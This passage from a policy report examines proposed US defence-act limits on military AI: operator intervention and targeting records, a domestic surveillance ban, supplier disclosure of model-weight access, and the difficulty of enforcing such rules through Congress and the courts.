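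The Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the 2027 defence act, which it finished on 10 June. Most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons came from a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require that operators be able to intervene and that the department keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records might have settled whether Claude contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. The draft would also create a central collection of failures and near misses.

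The draft's surveillance ban is harder to assess. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the country. Arms Control Today found its protections less specific than those in other senators' bills. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives would deny funding for AI used in domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. Agencies can generally buy records without a warrant, so the amendment would not cover that practice, which worried Amodei most.

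None of these limits was law in early December 2026. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's draft failed on 14 July, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Cooper and Burke wrote in October that the full House had passed its version but only a committee had passed the Senate's (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The House committee's version was less detailed and mainly required the department to update its own policy within a year. A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. The Senate committee's limits will take effect only if the final act keeps them.

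A bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would give the department more information about its suppliers, as Vincent reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, report security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This would address the department's fear of sabotage without excluding a company, but it wouldn't help anyone outside the department see how the department uses a model.

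Current reporting rules rely on agencies to describe their own conduct. The department must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to send an update if a waiver lasts longer than planned. According to Lawfare, intelligence agencies must also track the "lawfulness" of their AI systems, but an agency that reads the law unusually generously could meet this requirement and report no problems.

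Law can also be too slow for AI. The assessment framework that Congress ordered in the 2026 act isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. By then it may have replaced most of the models it used when the act passed. This is a good reason not to put technical standards in a statute, but a right to inspect records doesn't go out of date in the same way. Inspectors general, for example, still rely on a law from 1978. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed weapons rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. The failed vote in July suggests that a deadlocked Congress might let them lapse instead.

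Courts may not be able to enforce a surveillance ban on their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't show that the government would intercept their communications. An American whom the department profiled on a classified network would have the same difficulty, and a judge probably couldn't hear the case until an inspector or a whistleblower revealed the programme.
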